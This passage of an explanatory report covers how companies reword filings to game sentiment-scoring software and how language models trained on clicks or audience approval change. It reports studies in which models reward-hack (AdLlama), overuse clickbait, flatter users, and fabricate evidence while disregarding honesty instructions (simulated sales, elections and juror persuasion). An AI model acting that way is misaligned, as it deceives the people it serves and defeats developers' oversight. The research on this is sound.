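Smaller investors now have similar tools. In *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Wesley Gray, who runs an asset management firm, said that companies could once bury information deep in a document, but "now everyone has a supercomputer". According to *Earnings Releases* (2025), investors use AI to measure a report's tone and to flag phrases such as "supply chain disruption".

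### Counting negative words

Researchers long measured tone with a general psychological dictionary from Harvard, which marks "liability" as negative even though in finance it is an ordinary entry on a balance sheet. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published word lists made for company reports, after finding that almost three-quarters of the words on Harvard's negative list usually aren't negative in finance. Their lists became the leading ones for both trading programs and research.

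Cao and colleagues use a simpler formula than one that weighs positive words against negative ones:

negative score = listed negative words ÷ all words.

They leave out positive words because earlier studies found them less informative. The average report contains 1.63 listed words per 100. The invented example below uses many more, to show how rewording changes the score.

| Version | Text | Listed words | Score |
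|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Sales declined after the closure of two older plants. The restructuring finished late and required the termination of many contracts. | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Reworded | Sales were lower without two of our older plants. The reorganisation finished in June, not April, and ended many contracts. | 0 of 20 | 0% |

The listed words are "declined", "closure", "restructuring", "late" and "termination". The second version gives much the same bad news and adds how late the work was, but a program that only counts listed words will find none in it.

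A language model would probably treat "sales were lower" as bad news too. Fortune (2025) describes a study by S&P Global Market Intelligence in which language models classed "growth slowed less than expected" as positive. The models' scores closely matched those from older methods overall, but the study found that trading on the models' scores could have earned twice the excess return of the older methods. S&P sells data and analysis to investors, so it has an interest in that result.

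### What changed after 2011

Cao and colleagues used the publication of the finance list to test whether companies write for machines. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in a day or belonged to a known web crawler. They estimated each company's machine readership from downloads of its reports over the previous four quarters. A company could have learned roughly the same thing from the SEC's published logs or from its own investor relations staff.

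Until 2010, companies with many machine readers used about as many listed words as other companies, or slightly fewer. From 2012, each additional standard deviation of machine readership was associated with a further drop of 0.9 to 1.1 listed words per 1,000. The average report has 16 per 1,000.

Use of the negative words on the finance list fell, but use of those on Harvard's list rose slightly, by about half a word per thousand, when the researchers compared each company with itself over time. They suggest that managers were replacing words on the finance list with synonyms that appear only on Harvard's list.

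Companies with many machine readers also cut back on four other kinds of word from Loughran and McDonald's lists: legal terms such as "claimant", words of uncertainty such as "approximate", weak words such as "possibly" and strong words such as "always". The stock market had tended to respond badly to most of these.

Across all companies, words such as "restructuring", "restatement" and "misstatement" became rarer after 2011. This is weak evidence on its own, since companies recovering from the financial crisis may have had fewer such events to report. Cao and colleagues accounted for actual restructurings, restatements and forced departures of chief executives in their main test and got the same result.

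### Voices on earnings calls

Software can also score how a manager sounds. Cao and colleagues ran 43,462 recordings of earnings calls from 2010 to 2016 through an audio program that rated how positive and how excited each voice sounded, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Increases of one standard deviation in machine readership were associated with voices that sounded 0.28 standard deviations more positive. The link with excitement was much weaker. The difference in positivity barely changed when the researchers allowed for how far earnings had beaten analysts' forecasts, so good results didn't explain it.

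These results are less convincing than those on word choice. Nothing like the 2011 list divides the calls into before and after, and managers coached to impress human listeners would also sound more positive. Downloads of written reports are only an indirect measure of how many programs were analysing the calls.

### The case that machines caused the change

Companies with many machine readers tend to be large and heavily traded, so they might have changed their wording for other reasons. Cao and colleagues address this partly by looking at when the wording changed. They compared the third of reports expected to have the most machine readers with the third expected to have the fewest. In each group, they measured the gap between use of the finance list and use of the Harvard list. The two groups' gaps moved in parallel until 2011 and then diverged. Finance papers typically take about three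 years to get published, but the time varies a lot, so it would be a strange coincidence if an unrelated change in corporate writing had begun just as the paper introducing the finance list appeared.

Some companies could have responded before 2011, because Loughran and McDonald had put a draft online in 2009. But few are likely to have done so, since other researchers had cited it only ten times before 2011, compared with 243 by 2013.

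The comparison with Harvard's list is stronger evidence, because a general fashion for cheerful reports should have reduced the use of words from both lists. Companies also seem to have responded to incentives. The effect was about a third larger in the quarter of companies with the greatest need for outside money, though this difference was only marginally significant. It was about 40% smaller in the quarter of companies in the industries most likely to face lawsuits.

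Cao and colleagues looked for the same pattern after Google's 2018 release of BERT, a language model that takes account of word order. Companies with more shareholders equipped to use AI then cut the share of negative sentences in their annual reports more than other companies did. This finding adds less evidence than it seems to, because the data cover only one year after the release and the researchers measured tone with a financial version of BERT described in a 2020 paper. Companies writing in 2019 could hardly have been checking their drafts against that version.

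There is good evidence that companies adapted to the word list, but almost all of it comes from patterns in the reports. One executive who did describe the practice was Luke Ellis, chief executive of Man Group, an investment firm that was itself using AI to manage clients' money. He had coaching to avoid words that algorithms might pick up, and spoke of "a game of cat and mouse".

### Writing for language models

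A language model has no published list of negative words, but anyone can buy access to many of the models that investors use and test a draft on them. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, sets his students a similar exercise, in which they rearrange the sections of a company's report, without rewriting them, to get a more favourable response from a model. Some models are less likely to take account of material in the middle of a long document, so a company could benefit from putting bad news there.

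Bloomberg Government says some companies are already drafting reports so that AI models will miss or play down unwelcome facts, but it doesn't name any of the companies or say how many there are. The classroom exercise is therefore better evidence that this method works than that companies use it.

Keren Bar-Hava, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, tried to measure the practice in *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). An MD&A is the part of a company report in which managers explain the results. Bar-Hava asked ChatGPT and Gemini to rate 80 of them, from 20 large companies between 2021 and 2024, on a scale from 0 to 5 for how well the text suited machines and on another for signs of manipulated tone. Ratings for machine-friendliness rose steadily, and by 2024 over 60% of the companies scored high on both scales.

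These ratings can't show whom the companies were writing for. The first scale gives higher scores for measurable language, structured formatting and a consistent tone, which a careful writer might choose for human readers. Weak companies scored higher on manipulation, but one of the signs counted on that scale is "upbeat language despite poor financials", which only a company with poor financials can show. Bar-Hava treats the two models' agreement as confirmation, although both models could make the same mistakes.

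Other studies examine text written by AI, which is not necessarily written for AI to read. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 60% of investor relations staff said they used AI at work. *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* found that text resembling AI output became more common in the prepared part of earnings calls after GPT-4's release in early 2023, but not in managers' answers to questions. This suggests that managers had not merely picked up a chatbot's way of talking, which should have changed their answers too.

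AI-like text has a more positive tone on average, but this may not be a sign of deception. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, found that managers with stronger incentives to mislead investors tended to use less AI-generated language. Analysts' forecast errors also tended to be smaller for calls with more AI-generated language.

Companies can also respond to machine readers by publishing less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* compared companies before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies covered by analysts with technical backgrounds, who are more likely to use AI, issued fewer forecasts relative to other companies after the launch, a drop equal to 19.8% of the average rate. The paper's explanation is that a chatbot may mistake unrelated material for a company's forecast. A company with bad news can then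 stay silent and hope investors believe it forecast something better. Investors who know this trust real forecasts less, so companies gain less from publishing them.

Analysts reacted less to the forecasts that these companies still issued, which fits the idea that readers correct for unreliable information. But the analysts may have been correcting for the chatbot's errors rather than for flattering wording. The paper also acknowledges that AI may have changed the business prospects of companies with technical analysts, which would give those companies another reason to avoid forecasts.

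### Does the score lose its value?

The case for thinking so runs as follows:

1. Companies know how the software turns words into a score.
2. They can change their words cheaply.
3. Investors act on the score, so a better one is worth having.
4. Companies will therefore reword their reports, and the score will tell investors less about the business.

Rewording distorts comparisons between companies only if some companies reword more than others. Suppose three companies' honest reports would contain 24, 18 and 12 words per thousand from the software's list of negative words. If each company removes six, the figures become 18, 12 and 6, and an investor can compare the three as well as before. But if the first company needs a loan and removes 12 while the others change nothing, the figures become 12, 18 and 12, and the company with the most bad news looks as healthy as the one with the least.

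Cao and colleagues found differences between companies seeking money and companies fearing lawsuits, which suggests that some companies reword their statements more than others. They also found that scores from the finance list predicted share returns less well after 2011. Goodhart's law would explain this, but so would competition, since published methods of predicting returns often stop working once more traders use them.

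Investors can change their software, as they did when they moved from word lists to language models. In Levy's course, a second group of students tries to undo the bias that the first group introduced. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) tested a language model as a judge of companies' climate disclosures after a language model had improved the companies' answers. As long as the improved answers contained no false facts, the judge could still pick out the better companies, especially when it compared answers in pairs. But a company might fool the judge more easily if it could test its answers on it first.

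Writing for software can also help human readers. In *10 AI-Friendly Drafting Pointers for Earnings Release Drafters*, Romanek advises companies to replace "We saw meaningful progress in operating performance" with a percentage rise in a named measure of earnings. Cao and colleagues found that companies with more machine readers also made their tables and numbers easier for software to extract, which does not mislead anyone.

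But fast readers gain more than slow ones. In the minutes after a company published a report, the gap between the buying and selling prices of its shares widened more if the company had many machine readers. Dealers widen this gap to protect themselves from better-informed traders, which makes trading more expensive for everyone.

Managers who invent a rise in sales risk legal punishment, but a ban on lying does little to stop them from replacing "declined" with "were lower", which isn't a false statement. Still, The D&O Diary (2025) warns that wording shaped by AI could expose companies to more shareholder lawsuits. Cao, Liang and Moon argue in *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions* that machine readers may even make managers more careful with the accounts, because numbers such as sales are easier to verify than tone.

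## Training language models on clicks

A company that rewords its earnings report to improve a sentiment score has to do the work again every quarter. A developer can instead build the audience's response into the software that does the writing. The response can enter at three points:

- Selection: people or a language model write several finished texts, and measured or predicted clicks determine which one the audience sees.
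- Steering: while a language model is writing, a second program scores each possible next word and makes some words more likely. The language model itself stays the same.
- Training: the developer changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, so that it tends to produce text that gets more clicks.

Training changes everything the model writes afterwards. Meta has described one early case in unusual detail.

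### How AdLlama learned from old advertisements

Businesses that advertise on Facebook can enter ad text and ask a Meta tool for variations. They can edit or ignore the suggestions and run up to five versions of an ad, and Facebook favours the versions that perform best. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) explain how Meta trained AdLlama, a model for this tool, on clicks. The tool's first model, released in November 2023, was trained only to imitate example ads.

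Meta began by training a reward model, which scores texts. Many advertisers had already tested several human-written texts with the same image, title and target audience. From these tests Meta built about 7 million pairs and marked the text with the higher CTR as the winner. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two texts, the reward model's estimate of the chance that A beats B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

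Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the texts that actually won are given a high chance of winning. However, Facebook's software was already favouring the more successful texts during these tests, so the two texts in a pair may have reached somewhat different people.

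In the second stage, AdLlama wrote a variation *y* of an ad *x*, the reward model scored it, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring variations more likely. The aim was to maximise the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* KL − *α* length(*y*).

- *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far AdLlama has drifted from the model it started as. It is the average logarithm of how much likelier AdLlama is to write a text than the original model was. A text that has become ten times as likely counts for about 2.3. The penalty matters because the reward model learned from human-written ads and may score very different text badly.
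- length(*y*) is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the text. Without this penalty, AdLlama tended to write too much.
- *β* and *α* set the strength of the two penalties.

Even with the penalties, the ads became repetitive or irrelevant after a certain amount of training, while their scores kept rising. AdLlama was getting better at exploiting the reward model's mistakes, a form of Goodhart's law that researchers call reward hacking. Meta's team therefore picked an earlier version of AdLlama, using a small number of human ratings and a second reward model trained on different data.

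### The trial on Facebook

For ten weeks from February 16, 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to use either AdLlama or an improved imitation model. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (*p* = 0.0296), a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two more clicks per thousand views. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the relative increase from just under 1% to about 13%, so AdLlama probably raised the click-through rate, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

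Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, about 20 each instead of 17, but no more ads. Jiang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations also make the main result harder to interpret, because Facebook favours the best-performing version of each ad. Having more versions to choose from could raise CTR even if the average text were no better. Since both groups had an AI tool, the trial can't show whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do.

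Advertisers mostly want sales, but Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a proxy because purchases are too rare to give a steady measure. Suppose a million people see an ad, and AdLlama raises the number of clicks from 31,000 to 33,000. Sales rise from 620 to 660 if 2% of all visitors buy something, but stay at 620 if none of the extra 2,000 visitors do. The trial's reported results don't include purchases, so readers can't tell whether sales rose.

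The training objective doesn't measure truthfulness, so an ad that falsely announced the last day of a sale would earn the same reward as a true one. The advertiser had to select each variation before it ran, and knew the business well enough to catch errors, but also had a reason to overlook a profitable exaggeration.

AdLlama learned once, from old ads, and didn't update on the clicks that its own ads received. Jiang and colleagues suggest continuously updating it on those clicks in future, so that it could follow new trends and discover styles that no advertiser had tried. Each version would then learn from an audience that earlier versions had influenced, as in the retraining that performative prediction describes.

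### A judge that is right 57% of the time

AdLlama's reward model picked the text with the higher CTR in only about 57% of pairs it hadn't seen before, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the error comes from noise in the click data, because Meta included texts with as few as 2,000 views. If two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.2%, and each gets 2,000 views, the better one will get more clicks only about 64% of the time. Even a perfect judge would disagree with the recorded result in about a third of such pairs. A small advantage over guessing can also add up when training applies it to a very large number of texts.

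*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) shows how much the figure depends on the test. Jung and An used the archive of Upworthy headline tests, leaving out the period with faulty randomisation, and took the two headlines from each test whose click rates differed most clearly. They then compared models they only asked to pick the winner with models they had trained on earlier clicks.

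| Model | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AdLlama's reward model | Pick the better of two Facebook ad texts | About 57% |
| Qwen3-8B, asked | Pick the better of two clearly separated headlines | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | The same | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | The same | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | Pick the best of all the headlines in a test, about four on average | 46.1% |

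The last two rows describe the same trained model. It is good at telling a clear winner from a clear loser, but it misses the best headline in more than half of the tests, where several candidates may be almost equally good. So the 86.5% doesn't show that click prediction has improved by 30 points since AdLlama.

The gain from training on clicks is real, though, because Jung and An compared the two versions of Qwen3-8B on identical pairs. Before training, the model favoured headlines with question marks, which readers clicked less often. The training took 43 minutes on one Apple M5 Max, so a small publisher with its own test records could do the same. Jung and An suggest that such a predictor could serve as the reward model for a system that writes, but they haven't tried it.

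### Advertising systems in 2026

Since AdLlama's trial ended more than two years ago, companies have put other systems of this kind to use. *Interactor* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to write descriptions for search ads. In a test covering more than 140,000 advertisers and 60 million ad views, it raised advertising revenue by 0.74%. The share of descriptions that human raters put in the top grade rose by 7 percentage points. The company has used the model for most of its traffic since late May 2026. Revenue and rated quality both rose, but a rater who finds a description well written may be unable to tell whether the product matches it.

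*RELATE* (2026) uses a different reward, which combines the quality and diversity of the ad texts with the conversion rate, the share of viewers or visitors who go on to buy or sign up. This reward is closer to what advertisers want than clicks are. But purchases are rare and often come long after the ad, a problem that Meta avoided, so the system needs an extra method for working out which parts of a text contributed to them. News publishers face a similar choice of rewards. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) studies how a publisher could use language models to make articles more engaging while keeping to its preferred political slant.

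By the second quarter of 2026, more than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads, up from 4 million only months earlier, according to the trade site PPC Land. The tools now produce images and video as well as text. In one large test, advertisers who used Meta's video generator had conversion rates 3% higher than those who didn't, PPC Land reported. These figures don't show how many of the tools Meta trains on clicks.

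### How "shocking" took over

Reward hacking in AdLlama produced text bad enough for Meta's team to notice. Training on headline tests can cause a less obvious problem, where the model repeats whatever gave past winning headlines a small advantage.

Tong Wang, K. Sudhir and Hengguang Zhou studied this with more than 23,000 Upworthy headlines. They first used direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that needs no separate reward model. DPO shows the language model pairs of headlines and adjusts the model's weights to make each winner more likely relative to the loser. A setting called *β* again limits how far the model can drift.

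Sudhir (2026) reports in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, a set of slides for a marketing conference, that ordinary DPO made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common. It also led to the overuse of a few words and eliminated many rarer ones. *From What Works to Why It Works*, an abstract of the research, adds that the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%.

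A small advantage in the data is enough to produce such a jump. Suppose headlines with "shocking" win 55% of their tests. An editor would conclude that the word helps a little, but a training method that scores each headline separately rewards the model for adding the word wherever it fits, because it doesn't penalize repetition across headlines. The original tests also came from a site where the word was probably rare. If it appeared in nearly half of all headlines, it would soon lose its effect on readers, and the old click rates would no longer apply.

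The three researchers' remedy was to give the model explanations along with the results. Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025), in *Why it Works*, call these hypotheses and use them much as a scientist would use a theory. The method has four steps:

1. A language model looks at a small batch of headline pairs and suggests why the winners won. It might suggest that they focused on one person or included a concrete detail.
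2. The researchers test each suggestion by checking whether it improves the headlines that a model generates across the whole training set.
3. A search finds the combination of suggestions that works best.
4. They run DPO again with those suggestions included in the model's instructions.

The abstract describes *β* as limiting how far the model moves and the explanations as limiting where it moves. The guided model used less clickbait and exaggeration and kept a wider vocabulary, although the researchers hadn't targeted any of these directly. They also tried penalising clickbait, but that didn't improve the headlines on every measure. The explanations helped most when the model had few tests to learn from.

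Readers preferred the guided headlines, but accounts of the study differ on the margin. ScienceBlog's *AI That Asks “Why” Writes Better Headlines Than AI That Just Chases* reports that about 150 people chose the guided model's headline as the best 44% of the time, while ordinary AI headlines and human originals each got around 30%. The study's abstract, which seems to describe a later version, gives 38% for the guided model and 31.5% for ordinary training (*p* < 0.001). The abstract's lead of 6.5 points is safer to use than ScienceBlog's lead of about 14.

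The participants said which headline they preferred, which is different from clicking on one. They called the ordinary AI headlines catchy but suspicious, and a reader may well click on such a headline. A publisher paid by the click would want a live test before switching. The method also doesn't establish that its explanations are true. It keeps an explanation if the resulting headlines improve, and a mistaken theory of what readers like could also improve them.

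### Choosing among finished headlines

Selection is the oldest of the three methods, and newsrooms that run A/B tests already use it. In an ordinary test, half or more of the readers see a losing headline until the test ends. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) uses a language model to reduce the number of readers who do.

LOLA starts with the model's prediction of each headline's CTR and treats it as data from earlier readers. Suppose the model predicts 2% for headline A and 1% for headline B, and LOLA counts each prediction as 1,000 views. A then starts with 20 imaginary clicks and B with 10. If A gets 5 clicks from its first 500 real views and B gets 15, both have 25 clicks from 1,500 views. After another 500 views each with the same results, A is at 1.5% and B at 2%, so the real clicks have outweighed the model's wrong prediction.

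The algorithm can compare headlines that have had different numbers of views. It adds an allowance for uncertainty to each estimate, larger for headlines that fewer people have seen, and shows the next reader the headline with the highest total. This puts promising headlines in front of more readers early on while still occasionally showing those with few views.

Ye and colleagues tested LOLA in simulations based on records of 17,681 Upworthy headline tests. With little traffic, LOLA got 8–9% more clicks than a standard A/B test. With more traffic, it got 4–5% more clicks than either the A/B test or using the language model alone. The gains on a live site could differ.

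A reward model can also choose among candidate texts before any reader sees them. In *Let AI Entertain You* (2023), email subject lines written by ChatGPT did 2.8% worse in a live experiment, but when a reward model picked the best of several ChatGPT subject lines, they did 1% better. Meta now does something similar with whole advertisements. Its "Generative Recommender" uses a language model to match existing ads to users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI*.

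The benefit to newsrooms looks small so far. Chartbeat's *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* covers tests from the first half of 2025 in which editors included AI-suggested headlines. The AI headlines won 27% of the time and the originals 26%. Chartbeat, which sells the software, reports much bigger gains when it compares tests with AI headlines to tests without them. But editors decided when to use AI and had to label its headlines themselves, so the two sets of tests may have differed in other ways.

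### Steering one word at a time

Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, leave the language model's weights alone and adjust its choice of each word. One guide program scores how far the unfinished headline uses a chosen device, such as arousing curiosity. Another scores how much it resembles clickbait. The probability of the next word *y* becomes proportional to

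*p*(*y*) × e^(*λ*₁*S*(*y*) − *λ*₂*C*(*y*)),

where *p*(*y*) is the language model's own probability, *S* is the score for the chosen device, *C* is the clickbait score, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much each score counts.

Suppose the language model gives "wins" a probability of 50% and "stuns" 20%, so "wins" is 2.5 times as likely as "stuns". If "wins" has a clickbait score of 0.1 and "stuns" has 0.9, then with *λ*₂ set to 1 and no effect from the other guide, "wins" becomes about 5.6 times as likely. An editor who wanted a livelier headline could lower *λ*₂.

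The published examples are mixed. A plain headline about Lockheed Martin winning a $450 million Pentagon contract became "What is Behind the Pentagon's $450 Million Investment in Lockheed Martin?" with the clickbait guide off and "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" with it on. The second version is hardly more restrained, since it drops the amount and adds an insinuation.

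This may be because the guides learned from Reuters headlines and from clickbait versions that another language model wrote on request. The clickbait guide could separate the two almost perfectly, but it may only have recognised that model's idea of clickbait. Aperstein and colleagues used no click data and didn't test the headlines on readers. Their work shows how steering works, and a publisher could replace the first guide with one trained on clicks.

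Other studies have tested steering in the field. In *Applying Large Language Models to Sponsored Search Advertising*, Reisenbichler, Reutterer and Schweidel (2026) use keywords from top-ranked search results and the advertiser's own pages to guide how search ads are written, with a person overseeing the process.

### How the risks differ

Selecting among candidate texts can only yield one that somebody has already proposed. If an editor writes four accurate headlines, the winner will be accurate, however crude the measure. This protection weakens as the number of candidates grows and people stop reading them all. A reward model that picks one text from ten thousand will tend to pick one it overrates, much as AdLlama learned to produce such texts in training.

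Steering can produce sentences that nobody proposed, so an editor has to check the output. But the editor can set the guide's weight to zero to see what the model would have written without it. If the guide favours insinuation, the publisher can quickly remove it and keep the language model.

Habits learned in training can't be switched off this way. They may appear whenever anyone uses the model, even when a shop only wants to announce its holiday hours. The developer can go back to an earlier version, but first has to notice the problem, and a single headline containing "shocking" wouldn't reveal it. Wang and colleagues got their figures by comparing word counts across many headlines. If a model serves millions of businesses, the same habit would also spread to all of them at once.

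Selecting carefully from a trained model's output is only a partial remedy. If 43.7% of its headlines contain "shocking" and an editor asks for five, there is about a 94% chance that at least one will contain the word. If the word gives a headline even a slight advantage, that headline will then tend to win an A/B test.

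## Deception and flattery learned from audience feedback

A model that overuses "shocking" is tiresome, but audience feedback could teach worse habits, such as making things up or telling people what they want to hear. The argument that it will do so has three premises:

1. Audiences sometimes reward false or flattering content, because they can't check it or because they enjoy it.
2. Training makes a model produce more of whatever its audience rewards.
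3. Developers can instruct a model to be truthful, but the instruction is weaker than the reward.

If all three premises are true, a model trained on audience feedback will tend to become less honest, even if its developer wants the opposite. AdLlama's higher click-through rate supports the second premise. The first and third are more doubtful.

### Whether people reward flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, cite earlier work in which people often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews a study in which 11 language models protected users' self-image more often than human advisers did, by 45 percentage points on average. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models took whichever side the user was on.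 The datasets developers use to teach models what people prefer rewarded such behaviour.

Even when people like flattery, training a model on their preferences doesn't always make it more flattering. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), such training does so when agreeable answers make up a larger share of the high-scoring answers than of all answers. Suppose a user gets a date wrong and a model writes 100 replies, 30 of which accept the mistake. Training will make the model agree more often if 5 of the 10 highest-scoring replies accept the mistake, and correct people more often if only 2 do.

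Some users also dislike flattery once they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who stopped conversing with AI and used it only for practical tasks. People who stop chatting also stop rating chats, so a developer who counts thumbs-up clicks may never learn of their dislike.

Audiences reward false claims mainly when they can't tell that the claims are false, as when an online shopper reads a false claim that a watch case is made of soft silicone.

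### Competing for simulated audiences

The silicone claim comes from an experiment in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). The product description given to the model did not mention silicone.

El and Zou used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. For each of 1,024 sources per task, a model wrote two texts, and 20 people simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini each chose the one they preferred. The simulated people included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

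El and Zou then trained each model in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning taught it to imitate the winning texts and the reasoning that led to them. Text feedback did the same and also taught the model to predict what each of the 20 people thought of the two texts. On 1,024 new sources per task, the trained models usually beat their untrained versions.

| Task | Model | Win rate after rejection fine-tuning | Win rate after text feedback |
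|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% |

A larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then checked the texts for five problems. The next table gives the share of texts that it flagged.

| Problem | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
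|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
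| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Most of the rates rose, but Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training, although they also won more votes.

The abstract makes these results sound more dramatic. It reports a "6.3% increase in sales", but each simulated shopper had to buy one of two products, so total sales couldn't change. The figure means the trained model won 56.3% of the contests, 6.3 points more than an even split. The 4.9% gain in vote share and the 7.5% rise in engagement are the same kind of number.

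The abstract also pairs gains with harms from different models or training methods. The 6.3-point gain in sales came from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from Llama after text feedback. The election gain is Llama's, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism are Qwen's. Only the social media figures come from one model trained in one way. The abstract El and Zou published for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, has the same pairings. Correct pairings would give a similar result for elections, where Llama's disinformation rose 26.2% and its populism rose 8.5%. In sales, however, the version with the 6.3-point gain had only 5.7% more misrepresentation.

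The abstract reports the harms as relative increases, which also makes them easy to overestimate. Qwen's 188.6% rise in social media disinformation is an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more pitches in 1,024, and may be due to chance. GPT-4o judged each set of texts three times, and in two of those rounds it flagged exactly 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the other round.

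### What the simulation measured

GPT-4o's test for disinformation covered only numbers or quantitative claims that were missing from the source. One post that counts as disinformation under this test changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80. The test would miss an invented quotation and would flag a correct figure that the model added from its training data. The test for populism was based on phrases such as "fight for the people", which a candidate can use sincerely.

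The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The models gained at least as much approval on average in most comparisons, and populism rose by 14% to 25%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%, and social media disinformation fell in three of four cases. El and Zou acknowledge that the trends aren't consistent. The models could win over this audience without inventing more numbers, so competition for approval doesn't always lead to fabrication.

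Using models as both audience and judge is cheap and allowed El and Zou to test thousands of texts. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini may have the same blind spots. If both accept a certain kind of exaggeration, training could teach it and the judge would miss it. El and Zou had people check the judge's accuracy, which reduces this concern. The simulated audience is a bigger weakness, because its members never receive the watch case and so can't return it or leave an angry review.

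A test with real people partly addresses this criticism. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This result is less certain than the reported *p*-value of 0.00016 suggests, because the calculation treats every choice as independent even though each person made about 24. Still, it suggests that a model can learn what real shoppers like from the feedback of simulated ones.

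It doesn't show that real shoppers reward deception. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been deceptive, so people must have preferred the others for some other reason.

The experiment supports only a mild version of the third premise. After training, some models more often broke the instruction to be faithful, but at least 92% of the texts from every version contained no invented numbers.

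### Persuading a simulated juror

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tests the instruction under much more pressure, using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easy to identify. A larger Qwen model played a juror and gave its chance of convicting after each of the prosecutor's three messages. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that chance, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

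One version of the juror was stubborn and started at 10%. Before training, the smaller of two prosecutors, Qwen3-4B, raised this by 49 points. After 100 training steps, the increase was 86 points, to 96%. Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't trained on.

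Wei and colleagues then examined 8,800 trials to see which tactics were associated with a more convinced juror, allowing for the strength of each case. Misrepresentation, pressure to change one's belief and fabricated evidence were among the most successful. This supports the first premise, at least when the juror is a language model. But logical argument also worked well, so the prosecutor could earn its reward honestly, although the reward did not distinguish honest tactics from dishonest ones.

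Instructions did little to stop this. When Wei and colleagues added definitions of acceptable and unacceptable tactics to the prompt, the models initially used 6% to 14% fewer unacceptable ones. Training first on clean examples reduced unacceptable tactics by up to 45%. Both effects faded as persuasion training continued. In some cases, a model correctly listed the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning, then used them in its message to the juror. This is good evidence that training small models on a reward can lead them to disregard instructions.

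Some of what the models learned may not be deception. Wei and colleagues showed them fabricated claims and asked whether each was true. The longer a model had trained, the more often it labelled fabrications as real evidence, and it made more mistakes when asked in the middle of a trial. A model that can't recognise its own fabrications isn't lying in the usual sense, though it misleads the juror just as much.

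### Singling out vulnerable users

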